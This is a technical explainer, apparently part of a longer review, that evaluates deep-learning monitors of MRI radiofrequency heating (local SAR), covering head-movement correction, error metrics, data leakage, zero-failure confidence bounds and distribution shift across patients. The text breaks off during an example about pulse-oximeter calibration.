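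The whole procedure takes close to half an hour, mostly because the parallel-transmit simulation takes about 25 minutes. Labelling takes only 14 seconds. Doubling the grid cell size from 2 to 4 millimetres cuts the simulation to about 7 minutes.

### Updating the Q-matrices when the head moves

Even a perfect personal model describes the head in only one position. In simulations by Emre Kopanoglu, movement during a scan raised the peak local SAR by a factor of up to 3.1. Several studies have recorded movement on the scale he simulated, with shifts of over 20 millimetres in patients, children and older people. Mapping B1+ again after every movement is impractical, so a network that needs a fresh B1+ map cannot in practice update its prediction each time the patient moves.

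Blanter and colleagues predict the Q-matrices for the new position from those for the original one. They borrowed the general approach from *Rigid motion-resolved B1+ prediction using deep learning for real-time parallel-transmission pulse design*, in which Alix Plumley and colleagues predicted how B1+ maps change with head movement.

**Turning Q-matrices into images.** Most entries of a Q-matrix are complex numbers, which are awkward for a network designed for ordinary images. The team therefore replaced each set of matrices with 64 maps of real numbers. Each map shows the SAR that would result from one simple drive setting:

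- 8 maps with a single channel switched on
- 28 maps with two channels on and in phase, one for each pair of channels
- 28 maps with the same two channels a quarter of a cycle apart

These maps contain exactly the same information as the matrices. The single-channel maps give the diagonal entries, apart from a fixed scale. For channels m and n, call the in-phase value S₁ and the quarter-cycle value S₂. The off-diagonal entry then follows from

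real part of Qₘₙ = (S₁ − Qₘₘ − Qₙₙ) / 2

imaginary part of Qₘₙ = (Qₘₘ + Qₙₙ − S₂) / 2

At point A in the earlier two-channel example, each channel alone gave a SAR of 1. Driving both in phase gave 3.6, and driving them a quarter cycle apart gave 2.0. The real part is therefore (3.6 − 1 − 1)/2 = 0.8 and the imaginary part is (1 + 1 − 2.0)/2 = 0, the values the example started with.

After the networks have predicted the 64 maps for the new position, the same formulas convert them back into Q-matrices, and the scanner can compute the SAR for any drive setting. The conversion is exact, but it can enlarge a prediction error. Suppose the networks predict an in-phase value of 3.8 at A instead of 3.6, an error of less than 6%. The off-diagonal entry becomes 0.9, and with the channels in opposite phase the formula gives 1 + 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.2, half the true value of 0.4. A slightly larger error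 would produce a negative SAR, which is physically impossible. The relative error is smaller where the fields add up, which is usually where the peak lies.

The simulations used five body models in a generic eight-channel coil at 7 tesla, with the head in 33 positions. The team shrank two of the models by 10% so that they would not touch the coil. They trained the predictor on three models, used a fourth for tuning, and kept the fifth, a model of a girl called Billie, for the main test.

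Each network is a U-Net that handles one kind of movement, such as 5 millimetres to the right. Its training examples are pairs of positions that differ by this step, such as the centre and 5 millimetres right, or 5 and 10 millimetres right. The team reversed the pairs to train networks for movement to the left and towards the front. The networks were prone to memorising their training data because SAR maps are smooth and neighbouring slices look alike. The team therefore kept only every third slice, which left 1,300 examples for movement to the right and 1,560 for movement towards the back.

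Training a separate network for every possible displacement would be impractical, so the team passes the output of one network to the next. To predict the effect of moving 20 millimetres right and 10 back, it runs the rightward network four times and the backward network twice.

The error is the typical difference between the predicted and true maps, as a percentage of the typical true value, averaged over all slices and all 64 maps. If the scanner kept using the old matrices, this error would average 37.9% across the sideways and front-to-back shifts. The networks reduced it to 7.8%. In the worst position, it fell from 67.2% to 14.5%. When the head turned from side to side, the average fell from 32.0% to 9.9%.

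Splitting a movement into small steps gave more accurate predictions than treating it as a single shift. Two 5-millimetre steps towards the back gave an error of 7.4%, against 10.5% for a network trained directly on the 10-millimetre shift. Part of the difference is due to the amount of training data, since the simulated positions contain more 5-millimetre pairs. When the team cut the 5-millimetre training set to a similar size, two steps still did slightly better than one, with an error of 9.5%.

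The networks also still worked despite a small mismatch in position. For a head that had moved 4 millimetres, the 5-millimetre network reduced the error from 12.2% to 3.8%.

To measure the error that chaining adds, the team passed the matrices through one network for a move to the right, then through another for an equal move to the left. A perfect pair of networks would return the original maps.

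| Chain | Networks | Error if uncorrected | Error after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, one step out and back | 2 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Round trips with four steps | 4 | 0 | 5.0% on average |
| Round trip with eight steps | 8 | 0 | 18.6% |
| 10 mm right and 10 mm back, direct | 4 | 44.3% | 9.1% to 9.9% |
| 10 mm right and 10 mm back, with detours | 12 | 44.3% | 25.0% |

Blanter and colleagues estimate that each network adds about 1.5% error, the average over all seven round trips. The error per network is higher in the eight-step chain, at 2.3%, than in the two-step chains (about 1.6%) or the four-step chains (about 1.2%). A likely reason is that the first network receives simulated maps like those it was trained on, while each later one receives maps that already contain errors. The 1.5% estimate is therefore reasonable for short chains but too low for long ones.

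This matters for the team's proposal to add 2-millimetre networks, which would allow positions at 1-millimetre intervals. A 1-millimetre shift would then take three network steps, one of 5 millimetres to the right and two of 2 millimetres to the left. The existing networks already tolerate a 1-millimetre mismatch, so the extra steps may not be worth the error they add.

The legal limit applies to peak local SAR, but the map error is an average. The team therefore designed 35 realistic pulses for the centred head and computed the peak local SAR of each after 11 shifts. The average error in the peak fell from 35.9% with the old matrices to 13.5% with the predicted ones, and the largest underestimation fell from a factor of 2.14 to 1.3. In one example, the true peak was 1.02 W/kg, and the old matrices gave 0.70 while the networks gave 1.00. The team smoothed the predicted SAR maps before finding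 the peak, which removes noise but also tends to lower a sharp maximum.

These results assume that the starting matrices are exactly right for the patient. The team assumed this to isolate the effect of movement. They did not test nodding, tilting towards a shoulder or sliding along the length of the scanner, because earlier work had found that sideways and front-to-back shifts matter most. They also have not tried the networks on measured data.

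### What the scanner still has to measure or compute

| System | Needed at the scanner | The network predicts | Computed from physics during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meliadò and colleagues | B1+ maps with phase | SAR | Nothing |
| Gokyar and colleagues | B1+ maps and a structural image | SAR | Nothing |
| Brink and colleagues | One anatomical scan and up to half an hour | Tissue labels | Electric fields, Q-matrices and SAR |
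| Blanter and colleagues | Starting Q-matrices and tracking of head movement | Q-matrices after the movement | Starting Q-matrices, and SAR from the new ones |

Keeping the solver has advantages beyond accuracy. If researchers settle on a higher conductivity for white matter, Brink and colleagues can enter the new value and run the solver again, while the other teams would have to repeat their simulations and retrain their networks. Mistakes are also easier to find, because a radiographer can see that a sinus is missing from a labelled head but can't tell by looking at a SAR map that a hot spot is missing.

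Measured B1+ maps have the advantage of reflecting where the antennas actually sit on the patient and how much power is lost on the way to them. A solver computes the fields of the coil as its designers modelled it, and an anatomical scan would not show whether a channel was delivering less power than expected.

The systems also differ in what they output. The network of Meliadò and colleagues takes a B1+ map and predicts SAR only for the drive setting that produced it. Pulses for parallel transmission often step through several drive settings within a few milliseconds, and a supervisor that has to check them all needs Q-matrices. In 2022, Brink and colleagues raised this objection to the direct networks, which nobody had yet shown working in a complete parallel-transmit procedure.

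Training could also incorporate physics by penalizing any predicted field that violates Maxwell's equations. Networks trained this way are called physics-informed. The penalties that Meliadò's group published compare the prediction only with the simulated answer, so a SAR map that no real electric field could produce receives no extra penalty. The method of Martinez and colleagues, by contrast, uses formulas instead of a network.

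Blanter and colleagues suggest combining their networks with a personal model like Brink's, which would supply the starting matrices. Producing the first set would take up to half an hour. After that, at 16 milliseconds per slice, one pass through a 136-slice head takes about 2.2 seconds, and a chain of six networks would take about 13 seconds if each needs that long. The scanner would have to pause or use a more cautious limit in the meantime. Blanter and colleagues note that processing the whole head at once could shorten the delay, but they have not yet built that version.

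## Measuring a monitor's error against simulated truth

Blanter and colleagues' networks had an average map error of 7.8% for sideways and front-to-back movements, but in the worst case the true peak local SAR was 1.3 times the predicted peak. The 7.8% is an average over the whole head, most of which stays cool.

An average over a map can hide a large error at the peak. For example, suppose 999 points on a 1,000-point map have a local SAR of 1 W/kg and one has 10 W/kg. If a monitor predicts the 999 exactly but gives 7 W/kg for the last point, its peak is 30% too low. Yet the map error is only √(9/1,099), or about 9%, by the formula that Blanter and colleagues use (the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square true value). The 3-tesla body network of Meliado and colleagues had a similar weakness.

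Averages of the size of the error also treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although only underestimates are dangerous.

### Three scores for the peak

Three scores keep the peak and the direction of error in view:

- **Signed peak error:** (predicted peak − true peak) / true peak. A negative value is an underestimate.
- **Worst underestimation ratio:** the largest value of true peak / predicted peak among all test cases.
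- **Underestimation rate:** the share of test cases in which the predicted peak is below the true one.

A signed error of −20% corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 − 0.20) = 1.25. Papers differ on which sign marks an underestimate. Brink and colleagues count underestimates as positive, so their mean error of −1.5% is a slight overestimate.

In the following invented example, two monitors predict the peak for the same five patients, and the limit is 10 W/kg.

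| True peak (W/kg) | Monitor A | Signed error | Monitor B | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 0% | 4.4 | +10% |
| 5 | 5.1 | +2% | 5.5 | +10% |
| 8 | 7.8 | −2.5% | 8.8 | +10% |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 0% | 10.45 | +10% |
| 12 | 9.6 | −20% | 13.2 | +10% |

A's mean absolute error is 4.9% and B's is 10%. But A predicts 9.6 W/kg for the last patient, so it allows a scan that actually reaches 12 W/kg. B stops that scan but also stops a permissible one at 9.5 W/kg. A's worst underestimation ratio is 1.25 and its underestimation rate is 40%. B's worst ratio is 0.91, so it never underestimates and its rate is zero.

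The underestimation rate counts A's harmless −2.5% error and its dangerous −20% error equally. A team can fix this by first choosing a tolerance. If only underestimates of more than 10% count as failures, A fails in one case out of five.

The worst ratio is the most direct of the three scores, but testing more cases can only raise it or leave it unchanged. A worst ratio of 1.3 from one body is therefore weaker evidence than the same ratio from a hundred bodies.

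Percentages and ratios are also easy to confuse. In their test, Blanter and colleagues found that the old matrices underestimated one peak by a factor of 2.14, which put the prediction 53% below the truth. They report that the networks reduced this worst-case error to 13.5%. But the networks' own worst underestimate was a factor of 1.3, or 23% below the truth, so the 13.5% may instead be their error in the case where the old matrices did worst.

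### Keeping test bodies out of the training data

All these scores are valid only if there was no leakage, meaning that no information about the test cases reached the network during training. In heating monitors, leakage usually occurs because data from the same body appear in both the training and test sets. The slices in Blanter and colleagues' simulations are 1.8 millimetres apart, and neighbouring slices have very similar SAR. If one slice is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, a network can score well partly by memorising the training slice, which would not help it with a new patient.

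*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* shows how much leakage can inflate a network's score. The researchers trained networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. In one experiment they assigned the diagnoses at random, so there was no real pattern to learn. When they kept all of a person's MRI slices in either the training set or the test set, the networks scored 50%, the same as guessing. When they split the slices at random, so that slices from one brain could appear in both sets, the networks scored 95%, probably because they matched each brain to its label from training.

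The problem is hard to rule out from published papers. The review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it covered cut their images into slices or patches. Few of the studies that fed these pieces to a network reported whether they had kept all of each person's images on the same side of the split.

Blanter and colleagues measured the effect for SAR. They trained two versions of a network for a 5-millimetre movement towards the back of the coil, one with slices of the same bodies in both the training and test sets and one with whole bodies held out for testing. They then ran each version once for 5 millimetres and twice in a row for 10 millimetres.

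| Movement | Split | Map error without correction | Map error with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | Mixed slices | 17.05% | 3.06% |
| 5 mm | Whole bodies held out | 18.22% | 4.07% |
| 10 mm | Mixed slices | 31.79% | 6.1% |
| 10 mm | Whole bodies held out | 34.2% | 7.42% |

At 5 millimetres, the error was a third higher on the held-out body than on mixed slices. Some of the gap arose because the held-out body was slightly harder to begin with. The network removed 82% of the uncorrected error with mixed slices and 78% with whole bodies held out.

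Blanter and colleagues call the loss minor, and it is far smaller than in the diagnosis experiment, plausibly because their network receives the test body's own maps from before the movement. Memorizing other slices of that body would therefore help it less.

The size of the gap is still uncertain because the 4.07% comes from a single test body. When the team tested on each of four bodies in turn, the 5-millimetre error ranged from 2.9% to 4.7%. If they had used only the easiest of the four, holding out whole bodies would not have increased the error. The comparison also covers only map error, so it does not show how much leakage would make the worst underestimation ratio look better than it is.

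Other SAR predictors have been tested less strictly. Winkler and colleagues used 16,320 image pairs to train their 3-tesla network, 4,080 to validate it and 2,448 to test it. At 102 slices per body position, these correspond to exactly 160, 40 and 24 positions, which suggests that they split the data by position. If so, both bodies in the test set were also in the training set. Gokyar and colleagues, whose sets included slices from the same heads, found that a safety factor of 1.20 would prevent underestimation, but they limit this claim to the dataset they generated.

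Brink and colleagues and Meliadò and colleagues held out one person at a time, which makes good use of a small dataset but tests 10 or 23 slightly different networks. A hospital would presumably receive another network, trained on everyone in the dataset, with no one left to test it on.

### Counting bodies instead of drive settings

Once a body's Q-matrices are computed, evaluating another drive setting takes almost no extra computation, so test sets grow quickly. Meliadò and colleagues went from 250 drive settings per body to 1,000, which increased the number of cases from 5,750 to 23,000, but both sets contain the same 23 people.

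Errors within one body tend to occur together. A network that misjudges how fat is distributed in someone's pelvis may do so at many drive settings. *A deep learning method for image-based subject-specific local SAR assessment* reports an underestimation rate of 13%, which would be about 750 of 5,750 cases. These could be spread evenly, with about 33 among each body's 250 settings, or they could all come from three of the 23 bodies, with an underestimate at every setting. The rate is the same, but in the second case a particular kind of patient is always at risk.

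Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be as informative as the correlated ones. For n bodies with m drive settings each, the usual formula for estimating an average or a rate is

effective sample size = nm / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where r is the correlation between two results from the same body. If r is 0, every case counts fully and the 5,750 cases are worth 5,750. If r is 1, they are worth 23. With an illustrative r of 0.5, they are worth about 46, and going from 250 settings to 1,000 adds less than one case.

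This fits Meliadò and colleagues' finding that adding drive settings for the same bodies did not significantly change the safety factor they needed. Their result is good evidence that 250 settings describe those 23 people well enough, but it has no bearing on other people.

Extra drive settings still help search each body more thoroughly. A team can count a body as a failure if the monitor underestimates its peak by more than the tolerance at any tested setting. Adding settings then makes the test harder to pass but doesn't add trials, because each body still counts as one trial.

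### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose a team tests n bodies in this way and none of them fails. The true failure rate p, meaning the share of all patients whose bodies would fail, could still be above zero. If the team drew the bodies independently and at random from the patient population, each had a chance of 1 − p of passing, and the chance that all of them passed was

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a high p, such a clean result would be very unlikely. The convention for 95% confidence is to reject any p that would have given the clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

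p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 23 bodies, 0.05^(1/23) is 0.878, which leaves a failure rate of 12.2%.

| Independent bodies, none failing | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 12.2% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These figures are upper limits. A monitor that passes on 23 bodies may well fail on far fewer than 12.2% of patients, but the test alone cannot show this. Treating the 5,750 drive settings as independent would lower the limit to 0.05%.

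The formula also works for other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for small clinical trials. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives 99% confidence and raises the limit for 23 bodies to 18%. The formula applies only when there are no failures. If one of the 23 bodies fails, the 95% limit rises to about 19%. The team must also fix the tolerance before looking at the results, because otherwise they could widen it until every case passes.

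Drug researchers face the same problem with rare side effects. When none of n patients has a side effect, they often use 3/n as the 95% upper limit on its true rate. The plan for *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* called for 1,250 patients on the painkiller. If none had developed a liver problem, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. The shortcut is too crude for very small samples, and for five bodies it gives an upper limit of 60% instead of 45%.

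To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a heating monitor fails in no more than one patient in a thousand, testers would need 2,995 independent body models and no failures. Nobody has that many models, so the claim would also need other support, such as a physical argument that limits how wrong the prediction can be.

### Bodies and drive settings are not random samples

Even the 12.2% figure assumes random sampling, and body libraries are not random samples. Their developers choose bodies because good scans exist, volunteers are available, or they want to represent a particular age, sex or build. Noetscher, Serano and colleagues (2021), in *Visible Human Project® female surface based computational phantom (Nelly)*, argue for using a single digital model of a woman to assess female patients aged 50 to 65 with a body mass index of 30 to 36. Such a model may be a reasonable stand-in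 for that group, but it cannot show how much women within the group differ.

Meliadò and colleagues state that they assumed their 23 models represent the entire patient population. If that assumption is wrong, the true failure rate could be above 12.2% even if the test itself was perfect. A library that deliberately includes very large, very small and unusual bodies may be better at finding failures than a random sample of the same size. But it still doesn't give a failure rate for the population, because nobody knows how much weight to give each kind of body.

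The drive settings raise a similar difficulty. Random settings are convenient, but a scanner uses settings that software has chosen to produce a good image. Meliadò and colleagues treated every random combination of strengths and phases as equally likely, which they think is probably far from the truth for many ways of designing pulses. If the software also looks for settings with a low *predicted* peak, it will tend to pick ones where the monitor's prediction is too low, and the underestimation rate in use could be higher than in the test.

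Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied a related effect in simulated driving. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor applied the brakes when it detected an imminent crash. They let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed, then replayed the same run with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage was the share of crashes it prevented. Further training of the network could lower this coverage even though the monitor was unchanged, because the remaining crashes were increasingly of kinds the monitor could not handle. In some cases the network alone became safer while the network and monitor together became less safe. A heating monitor's measured failure rate may likewise stop applying after a change to the pulse-design software.

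### A significance test is not a test of equivalence

Blanter and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare the peaks. Their 35 pulses gave 385 true peaks at the 11 shifted head positions, which they tested against the 385 peaks from the old matrices and then against the 385 from the networks.

The team used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. The test statistic D is the largest difference, at any SAR value, between the fractions of the two sets that lie below that value. The p-value is the probability of a D at least that large if the two distributions were the same. D was 0.10 (p = 0.035) for the old matrices and 0.03 (p = 0.99) for the networks. The team concluded that movement significantly affected the peak, that the networks' peaks did not differ significantly from the true ones, and that this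 supported their hypothesis that deep learning can correct for movement.

The p-value of 0.99 means only that the test found no clear difference between the networks' peaks and the true ones, not that they are equivalent. A small sample makes such a result more likely. With 35 values in each set instead of 385, a D of about 0.10 would have given a p-value above 0.95, and the old matrices would have counted as accurate by the same reasoning, although they underestimated one peak by a factor of 2.14.

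The test also doesn't match each prediction to its own case. If the true peaks of two pulses are 1 and 2 W/kg and a monitor predicts 2 and 1, the two sets contain the same numbers and D is zero, yet the monitor has underestimated the second peak by half. The team's case-by-case ratios, whose worst value was 1.3, are much better evidence about safety.

Finally, the 385 cases are far from independent. They consist of 35 pulses at 11 head positions in a single test body, Billie. The team tested the trained networks on other bodies only for map errors for two backward movements. The old matrices also ignore head position, so they give each pulse the same peak at all 11 positions. Their 385 values therefore include at most 35 different ones, which makes the p-value of 0.035 unreliable as well.

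To establish equivalence, a team would choose the largest acceptable error in advance and then show that the real error is smaller, using a confidence limit based on the number of bodies. Only underestimation is dangerous, so a one-sided test is enough. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and the methoxyflurane study's plan set its limit for the ratio of liver problems at 1.05. Blanter and colleagues' networks would have failed a requirement that every predicted peak be no more than 10% too low, because the worst prediction on the one body they tested was 23% too low.

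## How patients differ from the bodies used in training

A failure rate from a test on simulated bodies applies to a hospital only if the hospital's patients resemble those bodies. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build a monitor and the cases it is used on. For heating monitors, this can be a difference in the patient's build, age or health, the position of the head, the drive settings or the quality of the measured inputs.

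### A change in the mix or in the relation

Let x be what the monitor receives, such as an anatomical image, and y the true hazard. The probability of meeting a given pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

A change in p(x) is a change in the mix of cases. For example, the hospital sees more large patients than the test included, but a given input still goes with the same heating. A change in p(y | x) is a change in the relation between input and hazard, so the same input goes with different heating.

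A team can correct for a different mix of patients by reweighting its test results. Suppose a monitor fails on 1% of slim patients and 10% of obese ones. If obese patients make up 10% of the test set, the overall failure rate is 1.9%. In a hospital where they make up 40%, the rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. The team needs only the failure rate for each group and each group's share of the hospital's patients.

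Reweighting the test results cannot correct for a change in the relation between image and peak. Two patients might have identical anatomical images even though the white matter of one conducts electricity much better. Their peaks would differ, but a monitor that receives only the image would give both the same estimate, which would be wrong for at least one of them. If every simulation used the lower conductivity, the test results would not include the monitor's error for the patient with the higher conductivity, so reweighting could not account for it.

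The monitor's inputs determine whether a difference changes the mix of cases or the relation between inputs and heating. A supervisor with one fixed set of Q-matrices does not account for head position. When the head is off centre, the same drive setting produces different heating, so the relation has changed. The networks of Blanter and colleagues take the displacement into account, so an unusual position is only a rarer case. Simulating more positions can then improve the networks.

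### Body size

Blanter and colleagues tested on each of four body models in turn. After a 10-millimetre shift towards the back of the coil, the map error was between 5.6% and 7.4% for the models of a girl, a woman and an elderly man. It was 12.2% for Fats, a model of an obese man with a body mass index of 36. The other models in the study had indices from 15.3 to 22.4, so no model used in training or tuning had a build like his.

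At 5 millimetres, the networks did about equally well on all four bodies. The gap may have appeared only at the larger distance because that prediction uses two network steps in sequence.

With the old matrices, the error at 10 millimetres would have been at least 28.3% for any of the four bodies, so the networks still removed more than half of it, even for Fats.

One obese body is not enough to show how the error grows with weight. Fats may also be an easier case than a real patient of his build, because the team shrank his model by 10% to fit the coil. A full-sized head would sit closer to the transmit elements, where the fields change faster with position. The team calculated peak local SAR only for the girl, so the results don't show how far the networks would underestimate an obese patient's peak.

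Blanter and colleagues suggest training on more varied bodies, or training separate networks for groups such as children or people with a high body mass index. Separate networks would need many more body models. Only one of the five in this study was obese, so a network for obese patients would have had no second body for testing.

### Age, illness and implants

Brink and colleagues scanned ten healthy volunteers with an average age of 27. To check whether ten people were enough, the team repeated the procedure with as few as five. In the single-channel coil, the peak local SAR differed by no more than 3.1% from the result with all ten, so adding more healthy young adults would probably change little. The check did not include children or people with brain disease, two groups in which Brink and colleagues say the network might label tissues inconsistently.

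Among these studies, the best evidence on children comes from the girl in Blanter and colleagues' simulations. Networks trained only on adults did almost as well on her as on the slimmer adults, although they started from her own correct Q-matrices. The result is encouraging for tracking a child's movement, but it does not show whether a monitor trained on adults could predict a child's heating from an image or a field map.

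Newborns may differ from adults in which direction of movement raises SAR most. Kopanoglu (2022), in *Actual patient position versus safety models*, cites two studies of newborn models in which peak local SAR rose 2.1-fold and 2.25-fold, mainly when the baby moved along the length of the scanner. In adults, sideways and front-to-back shifts matter most. Kopanoglu attributes the difference to the newborn's small head in a large coil, which leaves more room at the sides. Blanter and colleagues' decision to leave out movement along the scanner might therefore not suit newborns.

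Brink and colleagues' network has no label for tumours, so it would have to label a tumour as some type of healthy tissue, and the solver would then use that tissue's conductivity. Adding a tumour label would solve only part of the problem, because Brink and colleagues don't know whether their current tissue groups could represent the electrical properties of diseased tissue.

Metal implants could cause larger errors. Metal usually leaves a dark gap in an MRI image, which the network would probably label as air or bone. Air and bone conduct poorly, but metal conducts extremely well, and an implant can concentrate the electric field at its ends. Neither Brink and colleagues nor Blanter and colleagues tested a body with an implant, so their error figures do not apply to patients who have one.

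### Head position

A patient's head can start the scan outside the position the safety model assumes, or it can move out of that position during the scan.

Kopanoglu, Deniz and colleagues (2020), in *Specific absorption rate implications of within-scan patient head motion*, simulated 104 head positions, with shifts of up to 20 millimetres and rotations of up to 20 degrees, and applied pulses designed for the central position. At worst, SAR averaged over the whole head rose by 60%, far less than the 3.1-fold rise in peak local SAR mentioned earlier. Movement raised the highest local SAR that any pulse could cause by only 42%. A pulse that causes little heating when the head is centred can therefore lose much of that advantage when the head moves, even though the coil's worst possible heating changes far less.

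Kopanoglu's later study concerns a patient who lies still but off centre. He placed one model of a woman at 161 positions in an eight-channel coil. At each position, software designed the pulses from that position's B1+ map, as a real scanner would. He then calculated the peak local SAR twice, once with the Q-matrices for the actual position and once with those of the safety model.

For slices across the head, the worst underestimation ratios were:

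| Positions in the safety model | Single-channel transmission | Parallel transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Centre and four positions 5 mm away | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| The same five and four positions 10 mm away | 2.7 | 2.8 |

With the centre-only model, the worst ratio was 3.8 for slices parallel to the face and 5.2 for slices that run from front to back. In the worst case for slices across the head, 13 cubic centimetres of tissue received more than twice the estimated peak. When the safety model included all 161 positions, it did not underestimate the peak but overestimated it by up to 11-fold.

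The average over the whole head was much less sensitive, with a worst ratio of 1.8. When one side of the head moves closer to some transmit elements, the other side moves away from the rest, so the changes in absorbed power partly cancel. Monitoring the average would therefore give little warning of the rise in the local peak.

Simple pulses gave some protection for slices across the head, where the worst ratio was 2.0 for pulses that used a single drive setting and 4.2 for pulses that stepped through five. According to Kopanoglu, an element close to the head produces a stronger field there, so the software turns it down to get an even image, which also reduces the heating nearby. With several drive settings, only the combined result has to be even, so individual settings can still drive a nearby element hard. The protection disappeared for the other slice directions, where the software has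 fewer useful ways to combine this coil's elements.

Real heads vary in position by similar distances. Kopanoglu scanned volunteers at 66 self-chosen positions in a 7-tesla parallel-transmit coil, and the front edge of the head varied by 30 millimetres. In seven public datasets with 102 people scanned at 3 tesla, the centre of the head varied by 26 millimetres from side to side and 36 millimetres from front to back.

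Kopanoglu warns that the ratios may not carry over to other coils. His simulated coil had no separate receive array between the head and the transmit elements, and such an array would keep the head further from those elements.

Williams, McElhinney and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Experimental Assessment of the Effects of Subject Motion on Local SAR*. They built a body model from a volunteer's scan, asked the volunteer to move as far as the tight-fitting receive helmet allowed, and simulated local SAR at the six measured positions. For pulses that were designed for the central position and stepped through several drive settings, local SAR rose by at most 16% for one pulse type and 17% for another. When the team redesigned single-setting pulses for the new positions, local SAR fell, which fits Kopanoglu's explanation of why simple pulses protect.

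These increases are comparable with the 3.1-fold figure for movement during a scan, not with the 5.2-fold figure for a wrong starting position. They come from one volunteer who was asked mainly to rotate the head, and Kopanoglu found rotation less important than sideways and front-to-back shifts. In a close-fitting coil, errors of tens of percent seem more likely than a fivefold error, but data from one volunteer cannot rule out larger errors. More caution is needed with a coil that leaves more room around the head.

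### Drive settings

The prostate network of Meliadò and colleagues learned only from drive settings in which every channel had the same strength and the phases varied. The team later tested it with strengths that varied as well, and compared it with four methods that choose among existing body models and involve no training. For each method and each type of drive setting, they calculated a margin that left a 0.1% chance of underestimation. After adding it, they measured how far the predictions were above the true peak on average:

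| Method | Random phases | Phases suited to the prostate | Random strengths and phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic body | 89% | 51% | 111–112% |
| Highest peak among the other bodies | 82% | 50% | 100–103% |
| Most similar body | 73% | 52% | 83–87% |
| Highest peak among the five most similar bodies | 66% | 47% | 82–86% |
| Network | 41% | 34% | 75–76% |

The ranges in the last column cover two ways of limiting the input power. The network's average overestimation rose by about 35 percentage points when the strengths were randomized as well as the phases. The other methods also got worse, by 10 to 23 points. Those methods aren't trained, so varying the strengths must make the peak harder to predict in general, which probably explains part of the network's decline. The rest is consistent with the network's lack of training on varied strengths. Meliadò and colleagues expect that such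 training would improve the result.

Outside the settings it was trained on, the network still had the lowest overestimation, but its lead over the five-body method, which looks up similar bodies, shrank from 25 points to between 7 and 10.

In this case, the shift did not make the network more prone to dangerous errors. Excluding outliers, the network needed a fixed safety factor of 1.36 when only the phases varied and as low as 1.22 when the strengths varied too, so most of the additional error was overestimation. The team could learn this only by simulating the new settings, because nothing in the network's design guarantees that it will overestimate when a drive setting is unfamiliar.

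### Simulated inputs and measured ones

A monitor can also receive unfamiliar data when the patient and position are similar to those used in training. The prostate network in *A deep learning method for image-based subject-specific local SAR assessment*, for example, was trained on simulated B1+ maps with added noise. Developers can imitate random noise fairly easily, but a systematic difference between the simulated and real fields is harder to imitate because they may not know what it looks like.

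Williams and colleagues' measurements suggest that such differences occur. Even with a model of the volunteer's own head, the simulated and measured B1+ maps had similar peak values but different patterns. They think a more accurate head model would improve the match. A network trained on simulated patterns would receive measured ones in use, and it might treat a fault in the simulation as a feature of the patient's anatomy.

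Meliadò and colleagues' test on measured maps covered only four healthy people, which is too few to show how often a restless patient, a faulty channel or a poorly calibrated map would cause underestimation.

The starting Q-matrices were exact in the study, but in a hospital they would come from an approximate model of the patient. Blanter and colleagues expect the networks to work on experimental data because a U-Net picks out image features at several scales and experimental data have a similar structure. This is a reason to run the experiment, but it gives no estimate of the error.

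Brink and colleagues avoided much of the problem by training on real 7-tesla scans, which include shading and faint regions. The remaining risk comes from other scanners and coils, which shade the image differently. The team expects this variation to be smaller than the differences between people, but all ten training scans came from one scanner with one head coil.

### When training has no similar cases

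Reweighting multiplies each test result by

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

which is how common that kind of case is in use, divided by how common it was in the test. If 40% of a hospital's patients are obese and none of the test bodies is, the weight for obese patients is 0.4 divided by zero. There is no result to multiply, and the other bodies provide no direct evidence about the missing group.

A single obese body makes the calculation possible but not reliable. Suppose a test set has 23 bodies, one of them obese. To match the hospital, that body must count for 40% of the result, and the other 22 share the remaining 60%. The usual formula for the effective sample size of weighted data is

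(Σw)² / Σw²

With these weights, the effective sample size is 1 / (0.4² + 22 × 0.0273²), or about 5.7, so the 23 bodies provide only as much information as fewer than six equally weighted ones. If the monitor passes on the one obese body, the reweighted failure rate for obese patients is zero, but a single pass is compatible with a true rate of up to 95%.

To fill such a gap, the team needs bodies of the missing kind or a method that relies less on similarity to past cases. A field solver doesn't need to have processed a similar body before, because Maxwell's equations hold for obese and slim patients alike. It can still give wrong results if the labels or tissue properties are incorrect.

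### Errors that no outcome reveals

Once a monitor is in use, a hospital can compare its inputs with the training data. Staff can record each patient's body mass index and head position, and software can check whether the drive settings and the noise in the field maps lie within the range used in training. These checks can detect a change in the mix of inputs, but they cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and harm if the inputs look normal, as they would in a patient whose tissue conducts unusually well.

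Later outcomes would not expose the error either, although they would for most medical predictions. A heating monitor could underestimate peak heating in one group of patients for years, and the records would look the same as if it were accurate.

The pulse oximeter shows how such an error can persist even when a true value is available. This fingertip clip estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and converts the ratio of the amounts absorbed into a saturation reading. Manufacturers calibrate this conversion on healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while a laboratory measures the saturation of their arterial blood. Readings that are too high are the more dangerous error because they hide a lack of oxygen.

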